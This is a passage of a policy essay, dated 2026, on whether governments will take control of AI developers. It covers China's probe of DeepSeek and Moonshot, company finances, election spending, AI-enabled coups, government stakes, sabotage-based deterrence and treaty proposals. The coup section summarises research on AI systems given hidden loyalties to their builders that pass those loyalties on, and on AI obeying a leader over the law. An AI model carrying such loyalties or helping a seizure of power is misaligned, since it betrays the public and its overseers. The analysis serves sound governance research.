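The CAC called in all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to both offices to question senior staff because it feared that military, police and company secrets had reached the United States, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). The original account, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the investigation. Anthropic's figures need independent confirmation because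 it competes with both developers and has reason to make them look bad. If the figures are roughly right, the regulator that approves Chinese chatbots apparently learned from an American company that Claude was answering some of those chatbots' users.

### Steering instead of seizing

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could nationalise its AI companies more easily than Washington could, but has less need to because it can already steer them. It says Washington misunderstands China when it assumes Beijing could simply nationalise them overnight. The essay compares state control to an exoskeleton that surrounds the industry and guides its movements without absorbing it. It sees the same approach in "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, services and government instead of concentrating it in a weapons programme, and in a 2025 law that promised continued support for private firms.

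The essay names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. Events in 2026 came close to three of them.

| Condition | Closest event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company becomes indispensable but resists official guidance | None known |
| A serious safety or political incident, including sensitive information that escapes official control | The requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly sent to Claude |
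| War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten China's computing power | No new crisis |
| An American or allied company crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Beijing loses control of computing power, for example through offshore data centres or foreign ownership | Meta's purchase of Manus, though the issue there was ownership and not computing power |

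The essay predicts that officials will respond first with tighter licensing, Party staff placed deeper inside companies, compulsory government access to models and limits on foreign use. In 2026 Beijing tightened controls on travel, investment and exports but did not seize a company. The forecast has held up so far, though it allows for so many intermediate steps that only an outright seizure could clearly refute it.

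The Chinese state's main reason for restraint in controlling its AI developers is the risk of losing talent. The developers depend on skilled engineers, open research and freedom to experiment, so a nationalised company that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to computing power. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control and argues that Beijing risks gradually over-steering its developers, while Washington risks a rushed takeover in a crisis.

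Travel limits keep today's leading engineers in China, but ambitious younger ones may decide to go abroad before their work becomes important enough for the state to restrict their travel. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that coming home might now be a "one way" journey. Any loss of talent would take years to hurt Chinese developers, which are doing well for now. The Straits Times reported in October that they had closed much of the gap with leading American developers over the summer, after months of tighter control.

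### Whether the developers already serve the state

Many American analysts think Beijing has already in effect nationalised its AI companies, and US officials have treated DeepSeek accordingly. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that they kept its models out of federal agencies because its servers are in China, where the government might obtain sensitive data. DeepSeek called this an "overstretching of the concept of national security".

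Sources disagree about how closely Chinese AI developers work with the military. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and related bodies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its list of restricted companies for allegedly supporting military modernisation, which Zhipu denied. But the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with Anthropic, whose engineers were working inside the National Security Agency.

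Procurement records show that the Chinese army wants DeepSeek's models, but not that the company works for the army. Anyone, including an army officer, can download DeepSeek's weights without contacting the company. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, and this was not taken as evidence that Meta worked for the Chinese government. The police requests in Anthropic's report are weak evidence for the same reason, since a customer's use of a product reveals little about the developer's intentions. Custom engineering for the army would be much stronger evidence, but the public evidence of it comes largely from an official whom Reuters did not name.

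The alleged traffic to Claude counts against the idea that DeepSeek is simply an arm of the state, because a company under close official command would be unlikely to send police data to an American competitor. Both companies seem to have cut corners to improve their products, as private firms sometimes do.

The better argument for state control is that Chinese developers would have to help if officials asked. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued, and won in one of two courts, and no Chinese developer is known to have tried anything similar. American officials are right to worry about this even if DeepSeek has never worked for the Chinese army. In peacetime, private owners still hold some power because they choose the products and the research, but they would probably lose it in a war.

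### Which came first

China had its basic controls over AI developers before its leading AI companies became successful. Party branches, data laws and the power to halt a share sale were all in place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Beijing had added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its American business was sold to a US company. The argument that gradual progress draws governments into AI therefore only partly applies to China, whose government already had these controls.

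AI progress changed what the state tried to control. The early chatbot rules mostly concerned the content that models might give Chinese users. After R1, officials began to protect the people and technology behind the models, and the sale of Manus and the arrival of Mythos led them to go further. The October draft came nearly 21 months after R1, so even this well-prepared government did not act quickly on a new kind of problem. It acted fastest against Ant, when officials used existing powers to punish a company that could lose its scheduled stock listing.

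Some of the Chinese controls, like the order against Fable 5, would miss a company that kept its best model private. The 2023 rules cover services for the public, and the October draft covers technology that leaves the country, so a developer that used a powerful system only for its own research in China would trigger neither. Officials would have to hear about it from the Party branch, the state investors or the firms that rent out computing power. Those channels could bring a warning well before any legal filing, but officials apparently did not learn from them that two leading developers were sending millions of requests to Claude.

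## Whether AI companies could outgrow or capture the state

The argument that governments will take control of AI assumes that a state is much stronger than the companies on its territory. This assumption looks safe today, when a letter from the Commerce Department can take Fable 5 offline and some of DeepSeek's staff need permission to travel. But the leading AI companies are growing much faster than any government's budget, and they could escape a state's control without defeating it. Officials might come to rely on a company's models, depend on its money to win office, or lose the experts who could check its claims. A few people inside a company or a government might also use AI to seize power from everyone else.

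### How big the companies are

The US government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and collected about $5.2 trillion. The companies' sums are smaller and less certain.

| Sum | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | $68 billion a year | Share prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate in late November 2026 | About $50 billion a year | Press report, unaudited |
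| Capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | The companies' own forecasts |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $900.9 billion, much of it spread to 2045 | Share prospectus |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Auditors don't normally audit a single quarter, but a company is legally liable for serious errors in a prospectus. OpenAI has published no accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites an anonymous source for its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue of about $50 billion had not changed in two months. An earlier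 figure was about $70 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the drop to accounting.

At these rates Anthropic takes in about one dollar for every hundred the federal government spends. Its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, down from more than 140% a quarter earlier, so it almost certainly won't keep up that pace. If it did, its revenue would match the federal government's 2025 income of $5.2 trillion in under three years. That would be about a sixth of today's American economy, and the government would be collecting taxes on the growth that produced it.

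Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but the company can't spend that. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. Together, those two sums would fund the federal government for about 12 days.

The big cloud companies operate on a scale closer to a state's. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of them plan to invest nearly as much this year as the roughly $900 billion the United States spent on defence in 2025. But they can't keep this up on their own income. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS) reports that five large technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. It also cites a November survey in which 52%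 of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut within six months. A government can raise taxes, but a company that spends more than it brings in depends on investors, who can stop funding it whenever they lose confidence.

### What money cannot buy

Much of a company's wealth consists of legal claims. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, which gives them power only as long as American courts enforce those voting rights. Courts also enforce the company's computing contracts and its customers' obligation to pay. A company that openly defied its government would still depend on that government's judges and police to protect its property.

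Data centres need land, permits and power lines. Forty-three American cities voted to restrict them in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A company can build elsewhere or generate its own power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. But generators need permits too, and a company that builds abroad would still need export licences to send controlled technology there.

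Size can even make a company easier to pressure. Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $5.9 billion a month, while its third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month. It cannot cancel about 70% of its $630 billion in main computing contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If an order like the one against Fable 5 covered every model Anthropic sells, its income would stop but it would still owe most of these payments. Its prospectus lists the conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

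The same commitments protect Anthropic in another way. Amazon and Google each hold stakes in it worth more than $100 billion, and Microsoft and SpaceX expect it to pay for their data centres. A president who ruined Anthropic would hurt some of the country's largest firms and many people's pensions. The government could still do it, but this becomes less likely as the potential damage grows.

### When government work runs on company models

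The government is a minor customer for the leading developers. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth about one dollar in every 700 of the company's revenue at its current rate. Officials could not force Anthropic to give way by taking their business elsewhere, so they used legal threats. Anthropic could refuse them because losing the contract cost it little.

The usual remedy for dependence on one supplier is to use several. In June, according to Fortune, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". But there are few leading suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of what businesses spend on language models they connect to their own software. OpenAI's published limits on military use also resemble Anthropic's.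 If every leading company refused the same request, having contracts with several of them would not help the Pentagon.

A government can also run its own copy of a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, which leaves the company with power only over the next version. That power depends on the speed of progress. At today's pace, a government could manage with its old model for the seven months the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. If progress ran ten times faster, a seven-month-old model would be almost six years behind by today's standards, and a company that withheld updates would have far more leverage.

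### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy before the congressional elections of 3 November. Neither simply represented the whole industry.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
| Donors include | Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
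| Spent | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

These results come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future looks more successful, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election filings that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

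The groups spent more than $21 million on one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost the primary in June despite Public First's support. Leading the Future's victory cost it a planned $25 million gift, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI employees. In South Carolina, an allied group backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

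Voters' hostility to AI limited what the election spending could do. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that crypto and AI groups spent a combined $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Crypto groups spent most of the $250 million, so these losses are weaker evidence about AI.

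These results are only partly reassuring. The two networks' combined $117 million equals about 15 hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Companies this rich could spend many times more, and in races that voters watch less closely. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX is also an AI developer, spent more than $445 million on the midterms, mostly on causes other than AI, and lost many of the contests he spent the most on.

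Political spending can also prevent a law without winning elections. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop one, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote. Companies have an easier task than reformers because, without a law, they keep control over training. Private access may matter even more than spending, since phone calls reportedly led Trump to postpone his executive order on AI. A company could also benefit from spending in support of stricter rules, if Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is right.

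### Losing the people who can judge

A government that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has to take the developer's word for it. Judging models takes experts, but ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, while many AI researchers own shares in companies worth over a trillion dollars. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Caroline Zier, who came from the Pentagon, now handles OpenAI's limits on military AI, using experience she gained at public expense to help a company decide what the military may do with its AI.

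Some of the remedies make the problem worse. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to assign its own staff to help the government test its models. This gives officials better information, but it comes from people whose employer wants the model approved. Private testers are more independent, although they recruit from the same small pool and often hope to work with the same companies again.

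Governments can rebuild expertise if they pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards, hires technical specialists directly. Congress will gain some knowledge in January, when Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, join the House. They can improve a bill, but inspecting a training run takes staff who can enter a laboratory and understand what they see there.

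### A seizure of power by a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Their argument, like the objection to Aschenbrenner's national project, rests on AI taking over the work of soldiers and officials, who could otherwise stop a coup by refusing to help. The report identifies three dangers:

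- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader instead of the law.
- The people who build a system hide a loyalty to themselves in it. The system might then pass this loyalty on to the later models it helps to create.
- A few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else can match.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be reported. As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 200 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, that chance rises to about 95%.

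Either a president or a company head could lead such a plot. Exclusive access could help both, but a president is better placed to demand obedient systems, while a company is better placed to build hidden loyalties into the models it sells. Moving control from companies to the state therefore reduces the danger of a plot led by a company head but can increase the danger of one led by a president.

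A coup using military AI is still mostly theoretical, because armed forces depend on people for almost all physical work. It becomes realistic once AI systems do much of an army's work, which could happen well before anyone has a decisive advantage over other countries. A plotter doesn't need that advantage, because they only have to be stronger than their own government for a few days.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments and companies agree on rules against using AI for a coup, test models for hidden loyalties, buy military systems from several developers, and give more people access to the strongest models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it would be to apply the rules against coups. Someone has to train a military AI to refuse illegal orders, yet the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of training as manipulation. A commander could tell a safeguard from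 sabotage much more easily if the company published its restrictions and outsiders tested the model than if the company kept the restrictions secret.

### What a government gets for its shares

The Trump administration has looked at a simpler way to gain influence: owning part of the companies. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9% of its shares, without a seat on the board. Intel said the government would have no special right to information and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. By July 2026 the stake was worth $67 billion, according to *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, an article in the minor outlet Artvoice.

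In July the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with early talks, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar proposal, under which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a public fund. OpenAI's part would have been worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*), and the plan might need an act of Congress. Altman had discussed it with Trump, two cabinet secretaries and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government*). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME asked Trump later in the year about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

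Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls these plans nationalization and treats OpenAI's offer as a payment to avoid attack. The claim about payment is plausible, since OpenAI made the offer while officials were holding back GPT-5.6. Calling the plans nationalization goes too far, because a 5% stake does not let a government own or control the company. An article in Common Dreams instead asks Congress to stop AI developers from selling shares to the public until they have a federal licence, which officials could use to pause training.

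Ordinary shares would give the government very little control over Anthropic. The founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined, so even a state that bought half the company could not direct it. A special share of its own can give the government more control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government took a "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president veto plant closures or a move abroad. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs. But Washington got its share in US Steel because it already had the legal power to block the purchase.

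Ownership would also give the government a reason to protect profits. A 5% stake would add only modestly to its existing financial interest, since federal tax already takes 21% of company profits and the stake would add about 4 points (5% of what remains). But share prices are public every day, and politicians like to claim credit for them. Trump has argued that his involvement helped Intel's shares to rise. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, a safety order that cut the share price by a tenth would cause a publicly reported paper loss of $10 billion for the government.

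In Germany, for example, the state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the supervisory board. American regulators, who had no stake in the company, exposed its cheating on diesel emissions in September 2015. The following month the premier's office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He said the company had only checked facts and legal points. Even so, the stake made the government look like a defender of the firm, and it had not helped the government find the cheating.

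The state's incentives would depend on which companies it held shares in. If it held shares in OpenAI alone, it would profit whenever it restricted Anthropic. Altman discussed the stake with officials including Howard Lutnick, who signed the order against Fable 5. Equal stakes in every developer would remove this temptation, but the fund holding them would lose money whenever the industry slowed down. Altman's model for the stake is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests Alaska's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. After Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016, his successor won office promising to restore it. Americans who received an AI dividend might defend it just as firmly.

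Private shareholders already create some of this pressure. The Common Dreams article argues that once millions of pension funds hold AI shares, their owners will oppose any slowdown. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. His voting power makes that promise easier to keep. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. Even though the founders can ignore other shareholders' votes, they will still need money if the company has to keep buying computing power.

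The British state took control of the English East India Company in stages over 85 years, beginning when the company ran short of money. By the 1770s the company governed Bengal and had its own army, and many members of Parliament held its shares. In 1773 it needed a loan of £1.4 million from the government. In return, Parliament limited its dividends, created a governor-general, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about political and military affairs. An act of 1784 set up a government board that could direct the company's political decisions, while the directors kept the trade and most appointments. After a rebellion that began among the company's own soldiers in 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army in 1858. A modern government might get a similar opening from an AI company's losses. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the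 third quarter (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). If investors stopped covering such losses, the government could demand a veto over training in return for a rescue.

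## Two proposals for states: deterrence by sabotage, or an agreed halt

If governments took the decisive choices about AI away from companies, they would still have to decide how to use that power. Aschenbrenner and the USCC wanted the United States to use it to win a race to superintelligence. Other writers want states to stop one another from winning, either by threatening to sabotage any country that tries or by agreeing to halt the most dangerous work.

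### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known case for sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

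Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning in a reply to critics.

1. A state with sole access to superhuman AI researchers could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even find a way round nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. Those rivals can reach the project, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to hide underground, and most companies guard their secrets poorly.
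4. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has good reason not to start.

They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. A country only months ahead could then pull far ahead of the others, or lose control of the AI it had built.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes these steps in *Refining MAIM* (2025). They run from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds examples such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics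 across a continent. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival a chance to back down after each step.

MAIM differs from the nuclear standoff because states would strike before the dangerous event, not after it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. States would not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the attacker could stay anonymous.

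Under the plan, states would have to tell each other which activities would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and accept some inspection. They would also have to act quickly. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for MIRI's technical governance team, that rivals must be able to detect and disrupt a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

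A company's own government also needs enough warning to respond in time, but it can send inspectors or a letter from the Commerce Department, while a foreign government can use only spies and attacks. For deterrence by sabotage to work, security at the laboratories would therefore have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival power spy on the work and interfere. Aschenbrenner's sealed and guarded computing cluster would not meet that condition, because it is designed to keep rivals out.

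Sabotage could also hasten the shift of power from companies to states. Delaney notes that private firms now make many of the key American decisions about AI, and expects Washington to become more involved if China starts attacking their projects. A company that loses a data centre to foreign sabotage would need its government's protection, and the government could ask for substantial control in return.

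### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if everyone knows what will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. MAIM has no trigger that clear. The proposers' main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, which MIRI considers about the last point at which a state could react. MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack.

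Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to make a state's limits clear, early and mild sabotage can do so. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody has written the threshold down, but it is less convincing about whether a rival has crossed it, because automated research can develop gradually, without an event as obvious as a national blackout.

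Suppose AI systems do 40% of a laboratory's research today, and the share rises by two percentage points a month. A rival that had promised to strike at full automation would have 30 months of notice, but by month 29 the share would be 98% and the laboratory would already have nearly all the extra speed from automation. A rival that struck at 60% would be attacking the laboratory for doing almost the same thing it had done a month earlier, when the share was 58%.

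Gradual progress therefore makes a rival's advance easier to notice but harder to act on at the right time. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, while a much faster one might take it by surprise. He adds that in a much slower one, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have no need to attack. MAIM works best in a takeoff of moderate speed, but a government could not be sure in advance how fast a takeoff would be.

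MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or the amount of computing power in one place. Counting chips is much easier than judging how much of a laboratory's thinking its software does. But a ban on large data centres would also delay useful AI, which supporters of deterrence wanted to preserve. A state that threatened to bomb these data centres would be enforcing something close to a halt, and it might as well ask its rival to agree to one.

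### What a rival can see and reach

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China can't observe each other well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much and satellites can't photograph them. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had strong reasons to watch Chinese developers. False alarms are also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and attack.

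Hendrycks and Khoja rightly answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, which would reduce mistakes. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening targets they can already see, but MIRI notes that this would be blackmail on a scale with little precedent.

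Dispersed computing would make the problem worse. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some spread over several sites. The proposers rely on today's projects needing huge, visible data centres, and hope that AI tools will help with verification if that changes. Arnold replies that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Barnett and Scher add that a state might miss the danger if a small amount of further training could make an existing model much more capable.

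Even a well-aimed attack might only slow a project down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can restart from the last undamaged copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

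Sabotage might still be useful if it only delayed a project. If each attack set the racing state back three months, and its rival could mount one every four months, the state would make one month of progress in every four. An eight-month breakout would then take 32 months. But Barnett and Scher suspect that states would run out of methods as each side repaired the weaknesses the other had used, so sabotage would stop working just as the projects became more dangerous.

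### Whether the threat would work

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Their reason, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as it would through sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

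Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still help. The racing state would have to spend money on fortifications instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would prove its intentions, so other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". That may be true, but the next steps are likely to be worse than sabotage. MIRI notes that if attacks on the project cannot stop it, the deterring state has to threaten wider punishment, which is much more likely to escalate out of control.

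Delaney broke the prediction into three parts and put a probability on each.

| What has to happen | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The figure is a personal judgement and quite sensitive to the estimates, since raising each by ten points would give 39%. Delaney's numbers still suggest that a government should not rely on MAIM alone.

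Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage matter less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making America's AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side's data centres staying vulnerable to attack. A country that protects its industry from attack also makes it harder for rivals to stop a secret project there.

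### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for an agreement using the assumptions of people who want America to race. They usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument.

The first danger they see is war between great powers. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. America could avoid this only if China failed to see the danger, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or thought it had a good chance of winning the race itself. But if China doesn't see the danger, America has no rival to race. Secrecy is unlikely to last on a project this large. And if China might win,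 the race is too close for America to have time for safety work. If China can steal the research, America loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

A project that survived this would risk losing control of its own AI, though Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely that is. They argue that a decisive advantage requires the AI's abilities to improve extremely fast, which leaves less time to develop new ways to control it. Any system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a mortal danger to the country that lost control of it.

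Finally, they think a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. The danger resembles the coups that Davidson and his colleagues described, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for the checks they proposed. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy by winning a race it had entered to defend democracy.

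The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs, but much weaker against people who want to build AI quickly for its economic benefits. A gradual takeoff also weakens the military belief, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. If AI abilities improve slowly, the losing side can see where the race is heading and intervene early, while the technology spreads between countries and helps the others keep up. Governments would then have less reason to race or to fear one another.

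Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty limited to superintelligence projects because they doubt that arms control for AI in general could work. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection involves a trade-off. It has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. The same difficulty defeated the Baruch Plan. Katzke and Futerman expect the trade-off to be mild for superintelligence because a project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and would have few ties to the rest of the economy.

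The second half of that claim is doubtful in a gradual takeoff. MIRI notes that AI abilities advance broadly, so training a model to write better software for customers may also make it better at AI research. The same data centre might then serve millions of customers and train a dangerous successor. An inspector would have to look inside it, where companies keep their trade secrets and the armed forces may run some of their systems.

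### From pivotal acts to an off switch

Support for a treaty has grown even at MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act once flourished. Its co-founder Yudkowsky argued for such an act in 2022, and in March 2023 he called in TIME for an international ban on frontier training, with countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A ban would have some of the same effect as burning all the GPUs, his earlier example of a pivotal act, but governments would enforce it by agreement and nobody would need a superintelligence first. MIRI, which had mainly done technical research on AI safety, turned towards policy and communications from the middle of 2023.

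Barnett and Scher's May 2025 agenda compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. The table gives their ratings of the risk under each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: Washington races to superintelligence and controls AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
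| Light touch: companies carry on with little government interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: states keep AI weak by threatening one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who think that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone less worried about losing control would see a smaller gap between the halt and the other options. The halt's low ratings also apply only if it works, and Barnett and Scher accept that it would be difficult to implement.

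They doubt the light-touch scenario can last, because governments will step in as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies. That is close to Herd's argument. But they don't assume that governments will then act wisely, since the national project they consider dangerous is one form that control could take.

They ask for the off switch before the halt. States would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and could do so without agreeing on how dangerous it is. Barnett and Scher suggest that an agreement might include:

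- tracking the location of all advanced AI chips;
- a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, where nobody could inspect or attack them;
- dismantling some data centres or chip factories, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922;
- deleting AI systems that can automate AI research.

The last measure may be necessary because a country with such systems could break out quickly even with few chips. It is also the hardest to check, since someone could copy a model file and easily hide it. The longer states wait to agree, the more they would have to delete and the less they could trust one another to have deleted it.

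A halt might last decades. Barnett and Scher admit that it would delay the benefits of AI, that the political will for it does not exist, and that it is not a complete strategy. An off switch could also serve an authoritarian government, so they rate the risk of bad government as medium even in the scenario they favour.

### A race between two states

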